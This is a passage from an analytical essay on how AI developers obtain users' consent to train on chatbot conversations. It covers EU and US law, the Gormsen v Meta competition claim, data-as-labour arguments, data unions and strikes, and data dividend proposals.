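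The argument from low stakes applies only to mundane conversations, but a default covers all of a person's conversations, including sensitive ones. Low stakes for most users don't help someone who described her HIV treatment under the default setting because she didn't know about temporary chats.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most consent to data use is neither real nor entirely absent. He says such consent should give a company only limited permission, along with duties to avoid harming or surprising people. If a chatbot user leaves the training setting on, the developer might be allowed to train on a request for a letter about a dishwasher after removing the names, but it wouldn't be allowed to train on an account of someone's illness. Users wouldn't have to read anything, but developers would have to sort the chats.

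### Does payment improve consent?

A programmer who chooses between Meta's contributor tier and its standard one sees two prices and the reason for the difference, so she makes a decision whichever she picks. She clearly knows more than she would with a preset switch, because a company can't offer people money for their data without mentioning that it wants the data. The discount also makes it clearer what a customer means by doing nothing, provided that the default is to pay full price and keep her privacy.

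Offering people a discount for their data isn't a threat, since it adds an option and takes none away. The usual worry is that money still makes their consent less voluntary. A student who can't afford the standard price has only one real option, which is to accept the discount and share her data. If every developer priced its products this way, privacy would become something that richer people buy. The student's consent could still be informed and sincere. The objection would be that she lacks alternatives, and forbidding her to sell her data wouldn't give her any.

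A discount for sharing data can amount to a surcharge for refusing. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month if the customer allows training on her data and $25 if she refuses. She can't tell from these prices whether the company is paying her $5 for the data or charging her $5 to leave it alone. That depends on what the company would have charged if it had no use for the data. If it would have charged $25, she is getting a discount. If it would have charged $20, she would be paying extra to refuse, so her agreement is weaker evidence that she doesn't mind.

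Tran and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that money also leads people to ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. On a 100-point scale, average willingness to give a chatbot access to one's chat history was 63 in return for more personalised answers and 61 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The averages were 17 and 25 for email, and 21 and 27 for access to the user's device. The offers were hypothetical, and real money might be more tempting, but the results suggest that people still consider the risks when offered something valuable.

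Paying users does nothing for the landlord or the sister. It may even leave them worse off, because someone who gets a discount for sharing has a reason to include other people's details. A freelance programmer who lets an AI developer train on her sessions keeps the savings, even though the code in those sessions may belong to her client.

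## What the law requires about consent and price

Users' complaints about consent and about price fall under different laws. Data protection law determines whether a developer needs users' consent to train on their data, and in Europe the developer often doesn't. American users depend mostly on the company's own terms and on rules against misleading people. Hardly any law covers whether users get enough in return for their data. The main exception is competition law, which in some countries bans dominant companies from imposing unfair prices. A British tribunal is due to hear a claim of that kind against Meta in 2028.

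### How EU law allows training without consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. Consent and legitimate interest are two of them, and neither ranks above the other. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how legitimate interest applies to AI. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer relying on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test.

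First, the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so most developers should pass this step easily.

Next, the processing must be necessary for that interest. If a developer could achieve its aim just as effectively without personal data, it must not use any. Regulators should also check that the amount of personal data used is proportionate.

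The final step is to weigh the developer's interest against people's interests and rights, which must not override it. Regulators consider how private the data is, how many people it concerns, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect this use when the company collected the data. A paragraph in a privacy policy doesn't create that expectation by itself. Benefits to users from the processing can count in the developer's favour. For Ana, these might include a better chatbot next year, but probably not free access to the current one, because she would have that even with training turned off.

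A developer that seems likely to fail the balancing exercise can add safeguards, such as replacing real names with fake ones, delaying training so that people have time to object, or offering an unconditional opt-out. Such an opt-out goes further than the GDPR requires. When a company relies on legitimate interest, the GDPR gives people a right to object, but only on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. A European user who doesn't opt out hasn't consented in the legal sense, but the opt-out helps the developer justify relying on legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent.

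A developer that fails the test may still be able to use its model. If it trains the model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, so that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. Regulators can still act against the unlawful training.

### The dispute over Meta's public posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. According to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta revised its proposal after the EDPB's opinion and made further changes at the commission's request, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and filters on the training data and the model's output. The commission let training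 go ahead on 27 May 2025 without declaring it lawful, and required Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards worked.

A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. Its written reasons, summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), follow the three steps.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate commercial interest in developing an AI assistant. They noted that the EU's AI Act refers to the need to train models on huge amounts of data.

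To show necessity, Meta persuaded the court that it had examined alternatives, such as synthetic (artificially generated) data, and that none was equally suitable. Hamburg's data protection authority, which the court consulted, doubted that Meta needed so much personal data. This objection has some force because any one person's posts add very little, but Meta can't leave out everyone's. If regulators accept only alternatives that work just as well, a developer can nearly always reply that less data would make its model slightly worse.

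The harder arguments were about how to balance Meta's interests against those of its users. The court gave weight to three facts: the posts were already public, Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and users could object before training began. It also held that users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them about the plan. The court allowed Meta to use earlier posts too, although that reasoning doesn't cover them.

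Hamburg's authority disputed much of this, as Taylor Wessing reported after the hearing. It argued that posts visible only after logging in aren't public, and that people who wrote the older posts couldn't have foreseen AI training. It also denied that Meta should get full credit for removing details such as credit card numbers, since Meta had no need to process them. The EDPB's opinion supports that last point, because it tells regulators not to count measures the law already requires as extra safeguards. Hamburg's authority also began its own urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of training for at least three months, but Meta started on schedule.

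Verbraucherzentrale NRW made two further arguments that Meta needed consent. It argued that public posts include health information, which companies generally can't process on the basis of legitimate interest alone. It also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court rejected both arguments. On the second, it reasoned that Meta put Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training data without linking any individual user's records.

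The Cologne judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it came from urgent proceedings. A court with more time and evidence could decide differently in a full case. Either way, I would be wary of applying the judgment to chatbots.

 

The judges relied heavily on the posts being public, whereas chatbot conversations are private. But they also suggested that a company may need to explain less when training improves the product that people gave their data to, because users are more likely to expect it. That would help OpenAI when it uses ChatGPT conversations to improve ChatGPT. It would not help a company that gives people no way to object, which HmbBfDI found was the case with Meta's chatbot. People have a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest.

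The Irish regulator has since negotiated some limits. In December 2026 it announced that several large technology companies had committed not to train on private communications in Europe, such as emails and direct messages, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge*. The companies are unnamed, and the pledge may not cover what people type to a chatbot. The regulator has also opened a formal inquiry into whether X lawfully trained its Grok models on Europeans' public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

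In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding AI training to the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI models, a ground the Cologne court had already accepted, but they would still have to weigh it against people's rights. People would also get an unconditional right to object, which would give them a legal right to the kind of opt-out that developers now offer as a safeguard.

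### Consent or pay

When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires that people give it freely. European regulators have argued for years about whether consent is freely given if people have to pay to refuse. The dispute concerns advertising, but the same reasoning could apply if a company charged chatbot users to keep their conversations out of training.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook users who refuse certain data processing must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertisements and paying for a subscription, which started at €9.99 a month on the web. The European Data Protection Board responded in April 2024 that large platforms offering only those two options would in most cases fail to get valid consent. It urged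 them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising.

The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, after finding that Meta broke the Digital Markets Act by making users choose between consenting to personalised advertisements and paying for a service without advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose between fully personalised advertisements and advertisements that use less of their data, starting in January 2026.

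These cases are about consent, but the phrase "appropriate fee" also makes price relevant. To judge whether €9.99 is appropriate, a regulator needs some idea of what the service costs to run and what the company earns from the data. But the fee is what a user pays for privacy, and nothing in these rulings requires a company to pay users who agree to share their data.

### American law and changing terms

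The US has no general federal law that requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data. A company describes its data practices in its privacy policy and terms of service, and users accept by signing up or continuing to use the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company's conduct is unfair or deceptive.

FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company could break this rule by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it had collected under stricter promises. When the FTC does act, the penalties can be heavy. It accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete face-recognition models built from their photos. But the rule mainly protects people from broken promises. A developer whose terms clearly allowed training from the start faces much less legal risk, even if few users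 read those terms.

On 20 August 2026, the streamer Warren Pandiscia filed a proposed class action against the video-streaming site Twitch and its owner, Amazon, over such a change of terms (Rijo, 2026, *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training*). He would still have to prove his allegations.

On 12 August, Twitch turned on generative AI training for every channel and added a setting that let streamers refuse it. The complaint alleges that Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up, and that Amazon had already been training on streams and chats for more than two years without disclosing it in the terms. Asked at a 2024 event whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models, Twitch executive Mike Minton answered "Yeah, for sure", though he described the work as prototyping.

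When someone asked Minton in August why the setting wasn't opt-in, he replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." This sounds like an admission that users would refuse, but it could also mean that people rarely change any setting. In that case, Twitch can infer little about what users want, whether they leave training on or fail to opt in.

Pandiscia's contract argument doesn't depend on what users want. Until 11 August, Twitch's licence to use streamers' content was tied to "monetizing the Twitch Services". The next day, Twitch replaced that phrase with a reference to its own or its affiliates' business, which would include Amazon's. If the old wording didn't cover training Amazon's models, any such training before the change broke the contract. Twitch could respond that some of the training served its own site, for instance by improving captions.

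The new setting also lets channel owners decide whether Amazon can train on the messages viewers type in their streams, and the viewers have no say.

The complaint includes a claim for unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a defendant give up a benefit that it would be unjust to keep. This is the part of the case most relevant to price, but a streamer who had validly agreed to the training could hardly use it to argue that Twitch should have paid more.

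Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on another proposed class action, filed in a California federal court in October 2026. It alleges that OpenAI extracted "vast amounts of highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained on it. US law is stricter about consent for children under 13 than for adults. A service that knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13 generally needs a parent's verifiable consent. That rule doesn't cover a 15-year-old, so a claim on her behalf would need another legal basis.

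### A British claim about price

Proving that a company broke data protection law doesn't necessarily get users paid. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claimant sought compensation for more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had tracked their browsing without consent. The UK Supreme Court held that the data protection statute then in force allowed compensation for financial loss or distress, but not for the breach itself. The claim failed because the claimant didn't try to prove loss or distress for each user.

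In *Gormsen v Meta*, Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition lawyer, represents more than 46 million people in the UK who have or had Facebook accounts. She alleges that Meta abused a dominant position by requiring them, as a condition of using Facebook, to hand over data about what they did on Instagram and on other companies' websites and apps. British competition law forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair purchase or selling prices. Gormsen argues that Meta took too much data in return for Facebook or, equivalently, paid users too little for their data. Fountain Court (2026), the chambers of one of her barristers, puts the claim at about £3 billion, or roughly £65 per person.

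The Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026) sets out how Gormsen plans to show what a fair price would have been. One method compares Facebook before and after the change. She says that Facebook was already very profitable when it collected data only on its own platform, and could demand more only once it had eliminated effective competition. She also points to Apple's 2021 decision to make apps ask iPhone users before tracking them. Many users refused, and Facebook estimated the financial impact at around $10 billion.

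Her other main method is Nash's bargaining solution, adjusted for each side's bargaining power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user's outside data earns Facebook £10 a year and that the user would share it for no less than £4. The deal creates a gain of £6. With equal bargaining power, Facebook should pay the user £7, which covers the £4 loss and half the gain. If Facebook has twice the user's bargaining power, it should pay £6.

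This calculation leaves out Facebook's great value to its users, because Gormsen assumes that they could have kept Facebook while refusing the extra tracking. Meta would do much better if the tribunal treated Facebook and all the data as a single exchange, because the whole value of the service would then be set against the value of users' data. The same choice decided whether Ana or the developer owed money in the earlier examples of an equal split.

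Meta denies that it was dominant, that it abused its position and that users lost anything. It says that it would never have paid them, and that no online platform funded by people's attention pays its users. Meta gives a discount to AI customers who share their data, which shows that it will give up revenue for data when customers can easily withhold it. But those customers, unlike Facebook's users, are buying a service. Meta's argument is also strong because, faced with more competition, it might have tracked people less instead of paying them, which would have given users more privacy but no cash.

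Gormsen therefore added a claim for what English lawyers call user damages. In 1914 a judge illustrated the idea with the example of a man who takes another's horse from its stable and returns it unharmed. The owner has lost nothing, but the man still owes him a hire fee. On this approach, the tribunal would estimate the fee that a reasonable buyer and seller would have agreed for the data, even if Meta would have refused to negotiate. Even users who would never have consented to sell their data could receive this fee.

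Meta argued that user damages aren't available in competition cases and that users had agreed to its terms anyway. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal on 29 July 2026. The court considered it at least arguable that consent has no effect if a dominant company obtained it through exploitative terms. The judges left the questions of whether Meta's terms were exploitative and whether users are owed anything to the trial, which is listed for October 2028.

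No court has yet awarded user damages for a breach of competition law. Ojukwu and Tweddell argue in *Something for nothing* (2026) that English courts are better placed to do so than courts in the US or EU countries, because England combines a ban on exploitative pricing, a settled theory of user damages and a procedure for claims on behalf of millions of people. American antitrust law generally lets a monopolist charge whatever price it can get if it gained and kept its monopoly lawfully.

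Even if Gormsen wins, most chatbot users would struggle to bring a similar claim over AI training. They would have to show that the developer was dominant and that it imposed the training on them, but they can choose among several chatbots, and many can turn the training off. Google Search might be an easier target, since a US court has already found that Google holds a monopoly in search. But Google could point out that its users can also turn off the setting that saves their searches.

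## Treating data as labour and bargaining collectively

Users who have no legal claim to payment for their data might still get better terms by bargaining as a group, as workers do through trade unions. This idea builds on *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that people online neither receive money for their data nor pay directly for the services they use. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed unions for users in *Radical Markets* (2018). Lanier and Weyl also wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* with three others, which attributes the low price of data to dominant buyers.

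### What changes if data is labour

According to Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, companies now treat data as capital. They see it as a by-product of people's consumption that belongs to whoever collects it, and think the profits should reward entrepreneurs. If data is treated as labour, it belongs first to the people who produce it, and paying them encourages them to produce more and better data. On the capital view, people whose jobs AI takes over might live on a basic income and look for self-esteem outside work. On the labour view, they could earn money and some "digital dignity" by supplying data.

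The prediction about quality is based on the fact that the people who know most about a task often have no reason to supply data about it. Only Ana knows that the chatbot's first letter was useless because her landlord had already refused once. If nobody pays her to explain that, the developer must either hire an annotator, who has to guess, or get free feedback from users, as reCAPTCHA does with its puzzles. In 2018, Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought this might partly explain why AI had raised productivity so little.

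Since then, developers have built far more capable models without paying their users, so the lack of payment has held AI back less than the argument implied. But they have started paying hired professionals for their expertise, while still taking ordinary users' chats for free.

The prediction that payment would bring in more data also has a problem. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues studied a Microsoft programme that gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing, and estimated that active users barely changed how much they searched when the reward changed. They took this as a sign of monopsony, since a buyer can cut pay safely if sellers hardly react. But if users hardly react to a pay cut, a rise probably won't bring in much more data either. Payment might still improve the quality of data, which a count of searches doesn't measure.

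Two of the paper's authors, Lanier and Weyl, worked at Microsoft. The paper says that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers, because Facebook and Google relied more heavily on free data. A shorter summary for Brookings also raises the idea of a "minimum data wage" but leaves open how it would work for activities that people enjoy.

### Is a search query work?

Jonker (2025) distinguishes two conceptions of labour in *Is Data Labor?* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*). In the everyday conception, work takes effort and has a certain priority in our lives. For example, Joti, an investment analyst, is relaxing with a video game when her spouse calls her to dinner, so "I'm busy" is a poor excuse. Johan plays the same game for a living and is practising the same move, so his spouse can complain that he works at dinner time, but not that he is only playing.

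Now suppose a professor types some keywords into a search engine while researching a paper. She is working for her university, and the search company trains on her query and clicks. Is she also working for the search company? In the everyday sense, hardly. Producing the record takes no effort beyond the search itself, and she would never keep her family waiting because Google needed her clicks. (The retired plumber who spent ten years answering questions on a forum has a much better claim to have worked.)

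The other conception comes from political economy and concerns the reasons for labour law. Most people need a wage, a firm can usually replace a worker more easily than she can replace her job, and an employment contract leaves the employer free to decide much of what she does. Jonker finds the same pattern online, where nearly everyone hands over data, losing one user barely affects a platform, and the platform's terms let it reuse the data for purposes nobody has thought of yet. This all applies to the professor, so Jonker concludes that regulators should borrow from labour law to protect her, even if few people would call her search a job.

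Workers aren't the only people who are easy to replace, though. A supermarket wouldn't notice the loss of one shopper, yet shoppers get cheap bread without a union because they compare prices and supermarkets compete for them. Jonker replies that more competition wouldn't fix users' weak position, since every platform can ignore any one of them, but every supermarket can ignore any one shopper too. The more important difference is that few people compare chatbots' data terms as they compare bread prices. A ChatGPT user is better placed than most employees in one respect, because she can stop supplying data and keep the chatbot, while a worker who stops working loses her wage. The closest parallel with employment is the open-ended reuse of data.

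Jonker prefers the comparison with labour to two others. People who call data "the new oil" treat it as a commodity, but unlike oil, Ana's chats are about a person. Another proposal treats users as investors, who contribute capital and deserve a financial stake in the company. (Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues criticise the reverse view, in which the data is the company's capital.) Investors typically have the problem of knowing less than managers, and the usual remedy is disclosure. Jonker thinks disclosure would do little for users, because someone who fully understands the terms still can't change them.

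*Are We Horses?* (Kim and Vincent, 2026) calls scrolling and clicking a "thin" form of labour and argues that fair terms matter more than ownership. On that view, the professor doesn't have to count as an employee to have a complaint.

Wages for data could still be the wrong goal. Phenomenal World (2020) discusses Weyl's labour market for data alongside projects that would give people ownership of their data. Both approaches focus on what each person gets for her own data, but one user's chats can also reveal things about her sister. RadicalxChange's *Data Dignity* argues for collective bargaining on the grounds that if sharing data affects friends and families, people should decide about it together.

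### Why a group can bargain

Suppose again that a developer earns $1 billion a year from the chats of 100 million users, and that earnings grow in proportion to the number of users raised to the power 0.1, so doubling the number of users would add only 7%. A strike would then cost the developer the following amounts.

| Users who withhold their chats | Developer's yearly loss | Loss per striker |
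|---|---|---|
| One person | $1 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $10.5 million | $1.05 |
| 50% | $67 million | $1.34 |
| 90% | $206 million | $2.29 |
| Everyone | $1 billion | $10.00 |

The developer can ignore a single user, since answering her letter would cost more than the $1 her data is worth. Ten million users acting together can threaten a loss of $10.5 million, which is large enough to justify negotiating. That is still only $1.05 per user, so at that size the union's main advantage is that one negotiation covers everyone. The loss per striker rises steeply only when almost all users join, because then there are too few other users' chats to replace theirs.

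If the union and the developer split the avoided loss equally, each of the ten million members would still get only about 52 cents a year, before the union's own costs. Members might do better to ask for something that matters to them but costs the developer little, such as deleting chats after 30 days.

### Unions, cooperatives, trusts and strikes

People use several names for organisations that would bargain over data, and the differences affect how much say a user has.

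| Organisation | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data union | Negotiates with a platform on behalf of its users | Members and their representatives |
| Data cooperative | Pools its members' data and licenses it | Members, who own the cooperative |
| Data trust | Controls access to data for people's benefit | Trustees with a duty to those people |

A data trust doesn't have to give anyone a vote. Jonker adds that a trust manages a particular body of data, while a union handles users' continuing relationship with a platform. A trust might therefore set terms for Ana's old chats but have no say in how OpenAI treats her next year.

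Any of these organisations could use a data strike, which *Data Leverage* (2020) defines as withholding or deleting data to reduce what a company can train on. Chatbot users can withhold future data by opting out of training. Deleting past data does little harm to a finished model unless the company has to retrain it. People can coordinate a strike through a hashtag, without an organisation, but someone usually has to negotiate the terms for ending it.

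In an extract from their book, Posner and Weyl describe how a union might confront Facebook. It would recruit members by promising them higher payments, then threaten a strike. Members might simply stay off Facebook for a day, or they could log in through the union's own platform, so that the union could enforce the strike by limiting their access. Facebook would lose advertising revenue as well as data, as if striking car workers also refused to buy cars. The union would also certify the quality of members' data and help them develop skills that pay better.

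Posner and Weyl cite research that found British wages hardly rose in the early Industrial Revolution until unions gained strength, though they acknowledge that much else was changing at the time.

### What simulated strikes achieved

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested the idea on film recommendations. They took one million ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens, deleted those of randomly chosen strikers and retrained the recommender. They checked how well it picked out films that people had rated at least four stars out of five. If a user had given such ratings to ten of the films set aside for testing, the recommender chose ten films for her, and each correct choice counted as a hit. With everyone's data, it found 77.4% of the possible hits.

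The researchers compared strikers, who kept using the site without a personal history, with boycotters, who left it altogether. When 30% of users went on strike, hits fell from 77.4% to 76.7%, compared with 53.9% when 30% boycotted. Almost all of the boycott's effect came from the loss of customers, because the measure gives boycotters no hits. Losing 30% of users would by itself lower hits to 54.2%, so the missing training data accounts for only about 0.3 points.

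The strike lowered the system's score by 0.7 points. A system that recommended the same popular films to everyone would have scored 1.4 points below the full one, so by that measure the strike removed half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the system's performance to that of a method from 1999.

On a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit. Most of this loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. Users who kept sharing their data lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset, because the remaining ratings still contained most of the same patterns.

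The result is discouraging for chatbot users. A film site gives worse recommendations to a user whose ratings it lacks, but a ChatGPT user who opts out of training still gets the same model. A chatbot strike therefore mostly lacks the effect that worked well on the large dataset. It still deprives the developer of some people's training data, but this has little effect when the developer has plenty from others. The opt-out does make a strike very easy to join.

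Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* puts 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million people. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalisation is worth $1 billion in revenue to Netflix. If a strike by those users removed 37% of that, Netflix would lose $370 million, or less than $7 per striker. The researchers consider 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But getting 30% of users to act against one company at the same time is much harder.

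A strike can do more damage if it concentrates on one kind of data. When half the women in the MovieLens data went on strike, hits fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. A strike by half the horror fans hurt other horror fans about seven times as much as it hurt other users. These effects are tiny, but they suggest that speakers of a rare language would have more leverage over a chatbot's ability in that language than a random group of the same size. Translators between two common languages would have less leverage, because so many translations between those languages already exist.

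### Giving data to a rival

Users can also put pressure on a company by helping its competitors. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) calls this conscious data contribution. It simulates a large company with a full dataset and a small rival with almost none, each training models for four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest images, classifying pictures and detecting abusive comments.

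When the small rival received 5% of the data, it closed at least half of the gap between its starting performance and the large company's best. With 20%, it closed at least 80% of the gap on every task. If 30% of users gave their data to the rival and deleted it from the large company, the deletion closed at most another 5% of the gap. Both results occur because additional data helps a company less the more it already has.

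Contributing to a rival is also easier than striking, because people can share the same data with both companies and keep using the old service. But a new chatbot company needs expensive computers and a huge amount of text besides chats, whereas Vincent and Hecht deliberately chose models that were cheap to train. Donated chats might help a rival improve a decent model, but they wouldn't be enough to build one. And unless the rival agrees to better terms in advance, its contributors are again giving away their data.

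### Organisations that have tried it

Driver's Seat is a data cooperative for people who drive for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. Its free app recorded drivers' hours, mileage and pay, and showed them which companies paid best. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that the cooperative sold insights from the combined data to local governments. Members could receive a share of any profits and serve on the board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

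The Platform Co-op Directory now lists Driver's Seat as having ten members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with funding as its main challenge. It also lists ten workers, so the member count may leave out ordinary drivers. Even without a payout, the drivers benefited because the app helped each of them choose where to work. Ana would get no comparable benefit from pooling her letters to her landlord.

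Collectives on Vana, the data-pooling company that Kazlauskas runs, have agreed to sell data to AI developers. MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* reports that more than 140,000 Vana users contributed their Reddit data to train a model that would write Reddit posts. Members of a Reddit collective on Vana later passed r/datadao's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*, which lets Flower AI use part of the pool to train an open-source model called COLLECTIVE-1, under a licence the collective can revoke. The proceeds go towards running the collective and "potential contributor rewards", so the vote didn't guarantee members any cash.

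In June 2025, a group of Spotify listeners called Unwrapped voted to license their pooled listening data to SoloAI, a company that makes AI-generated entertainment. Vana's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data* says members had also earned digital tokens for contributing.

These sales show that ordinary users can pool data, vote and find an AI developer willing to take it, but Vana's typical payouts of a few dollars per person make a weak case for collective bargaining. The 140,000 Reddit contributors equal about 0.2% of the site's daily visitors in late 2023. They can sell a useful sample, but they can't credibly threaten a strike, because a developer with a licence from Reddit would lose very little if they withheld their posts.

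Some groups have bargained with platforms over things other than money. Li and colleagues cite Reddit's volunteer moderators, who negotiated together for better moderation tools. Moderators have three advantages that most chatbot users lack. They know exactly what work they do, they can stop doing it, and a forum can't quickly find others who know its rules and regulars.

### Unions that form around a task

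*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* proposes a market in which small contributors could sell data together without first building a permanent organisation. Of the 73 data deals it examines, the 15 with a public price but no sign of revenue sharing were worth at least $677.3 million in total. The only revenue-sharing deal with a public price was for $2,500. The paper attributes this pattern to three problems that make each other worse: records of who made the data are lost, contributors can't bargain, and buyers pay one fixed sum however useful the data becomes.

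Under the proposal, a developer would describe a task, such as answering tenants' questions in Icelandic. The market would test samples from many sources on small models and predict which combination would help most. The people behind those sources would then form a temporary data union for that task. Software would record how the developer used each source, and members would divide the payments according to their contributions.

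This would help people with unusual data find buyers, which they now struggle to do. However, someone would still have to measure contributions, which is difficult with millions of similar chats. The samples might also reveal so much that the developer no longer needed to buy the rest, a risk the paper leaves as an open problem. A temporary union also has little power to strike, because if its members asked for too much, the market would presumably recommend the next-best combination of sources.

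### Strikebreakers, substitutes and competition law

Strikes get harder to sustain as they grow, because each striker's return becomes worth more to the developer. In the earlier example, one more user's chats are worth about $1 a year to the developer before a strike, and about $7.90 once 90% of users have withheld theirs. A union that split the avoided loss equally with the developer would win each member only $1.14, so the developer could easily offer a few strikers more than that to come back. If the union won better privacy terms for every user, people could benefit without joining.

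Posner and Weyl expect social pressure to help, because people would be embarrassed to use Facebook while all their friends were on strike. That wouldn't work for a chatbot, since nobody can see whether Ana has turned off training. The union could instead control access to her account, but that would give it much of the power over her that she joined to escape. Posner and Weyl accept that data unions might abuse their authority but think the benefits outweigh this risk.

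Substitutes limit what even a disciplined union can charge. If a developer could replace ten million users' chats by spending $8 million on annotators and synthetic data, it wouldn't pay $10.5 million to end their strike. The quality of these substitutes is uncertain. Meta persuaded the court in Cologne that synthetic data couldn't replace its users' posts equally well, and a union of Facebook users could use the same argument when bargaining with Meta.

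Members may also want different things. A student might sell her chats for a dollar, while someone whose chats describe an illness might refuse at any price. A translator might want to stop the training altogether. A majority vote to sell would satisfy only the student. The cooperative could let people withdraw their own data, but the translator would still face competition from a model trained on everyone else's.

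Competition law could block a data union from the start. Independent sellers generally may not agree on a price, but labour unions are an exception. Posner and Weyl say that an internet provider that organised a data strike would have to set itself up as a labour union to avoid antitrust charges. A court might then ask whether its members are really workers. If the court used the everyday conception of labour, the professor who typed a search query would probably not count as a worker, and her union would look like a cartel. A union that signed up nearly every user would have the most bargaining power but would also look most like a monopoly.

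## Data dividends paid to everyone

A data dividend is a regular payment to the public or to users, funded by companies that profit from data or AI. Users wouldn't have to organise to get one if a government collected the money from AI companies and shared it out. If everyone got the same amount, nobody would have to work out what Ana's dishwasher post was worth.

The usual model for a data dividend is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has used the state's oil revenue to pay residents a yearly dividend for four decades. A government that wants to do the same with data has to decide what to tax, such as a company's revenue, the words its models write or its shares. It also has to decide whom to pay, whether to pay them equally, and whether to give the companies a licence to use people's data in return.

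### California's idea

In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he had asked his team to develop a data dividend because "your data has value and it belongs to you", according to Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*. KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* noted that he did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else.

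Newsom's reason suggests paying people for their own data, whereas Alaska's fund pays everyone the same amount. The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied the fund, told Forbes, in *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A ‘Data Dividend’*, that this is because the oil belongs to Alaskans equally. With data, people may ask whether theirs is worth more than their neighbour's. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of “Data Dividends”*, simulated several ways of dividing the money and found that seemingly harmless choices could concentrate it among a few people or create gaps between demographic groups.

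Nicholas Vincent then helped write a detailed plan for the state. The California Data Dividends Working Group drafted it as the *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, published the report in 2021 as *A Data Dividend that Works*. The group argues that data is "our data" and not "my data", because AI learns from what many people supply together.

The draft recommends taxing a company's Californian revenue at a rate that depends on how many Californians' data it stores. Small companies would pay nothing. The group chose revenue over profit because many companies that collect a lot of data report little profit while they expand. It also wanted a separate tax on sales of personal data, which might have covered deals like Reddit's licences. It left the rates to later research.

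The number of users is a rough measure of how much a developer depends on data. A developer that stores chats but never trains on them would pay as much as one with the same number of users that trains on them, and a developer with few users could train on the whole public web and pay almost nothing.

The group advised against sending cheques. It assumed the tax would raise $1.31 billion a year, a tenth of California's corporate tax revenue, or about $33 for each of 40 million residents. It preferred to spend the money on education, public wifi or savings accounts for newborns. It cited an estimate that closing the racial wealth gap would take $50,000 to $60,000 for each child born into the poorest quarter of families. At $55,000 each, $1.31 billion would fund about 24,000 accounts a year. That would change those children's prospects, but most Californians would get no visible benefit.

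### A fee on every generated word

Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Work Without Our Data*, proposed an "AI Dividend" for the whole United States. Large companies would pay a fee, starting at $0.001, for every word their models generate, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would divide all the money equally every few months.

The two men give practical reasons for equal shares. Nobody can tell whose writing helped a model produce a particular sentence, and trying to find out would invade people's privacy. If the government paid people by the word, they would also write large amounts of worthless text or have an AI write it.

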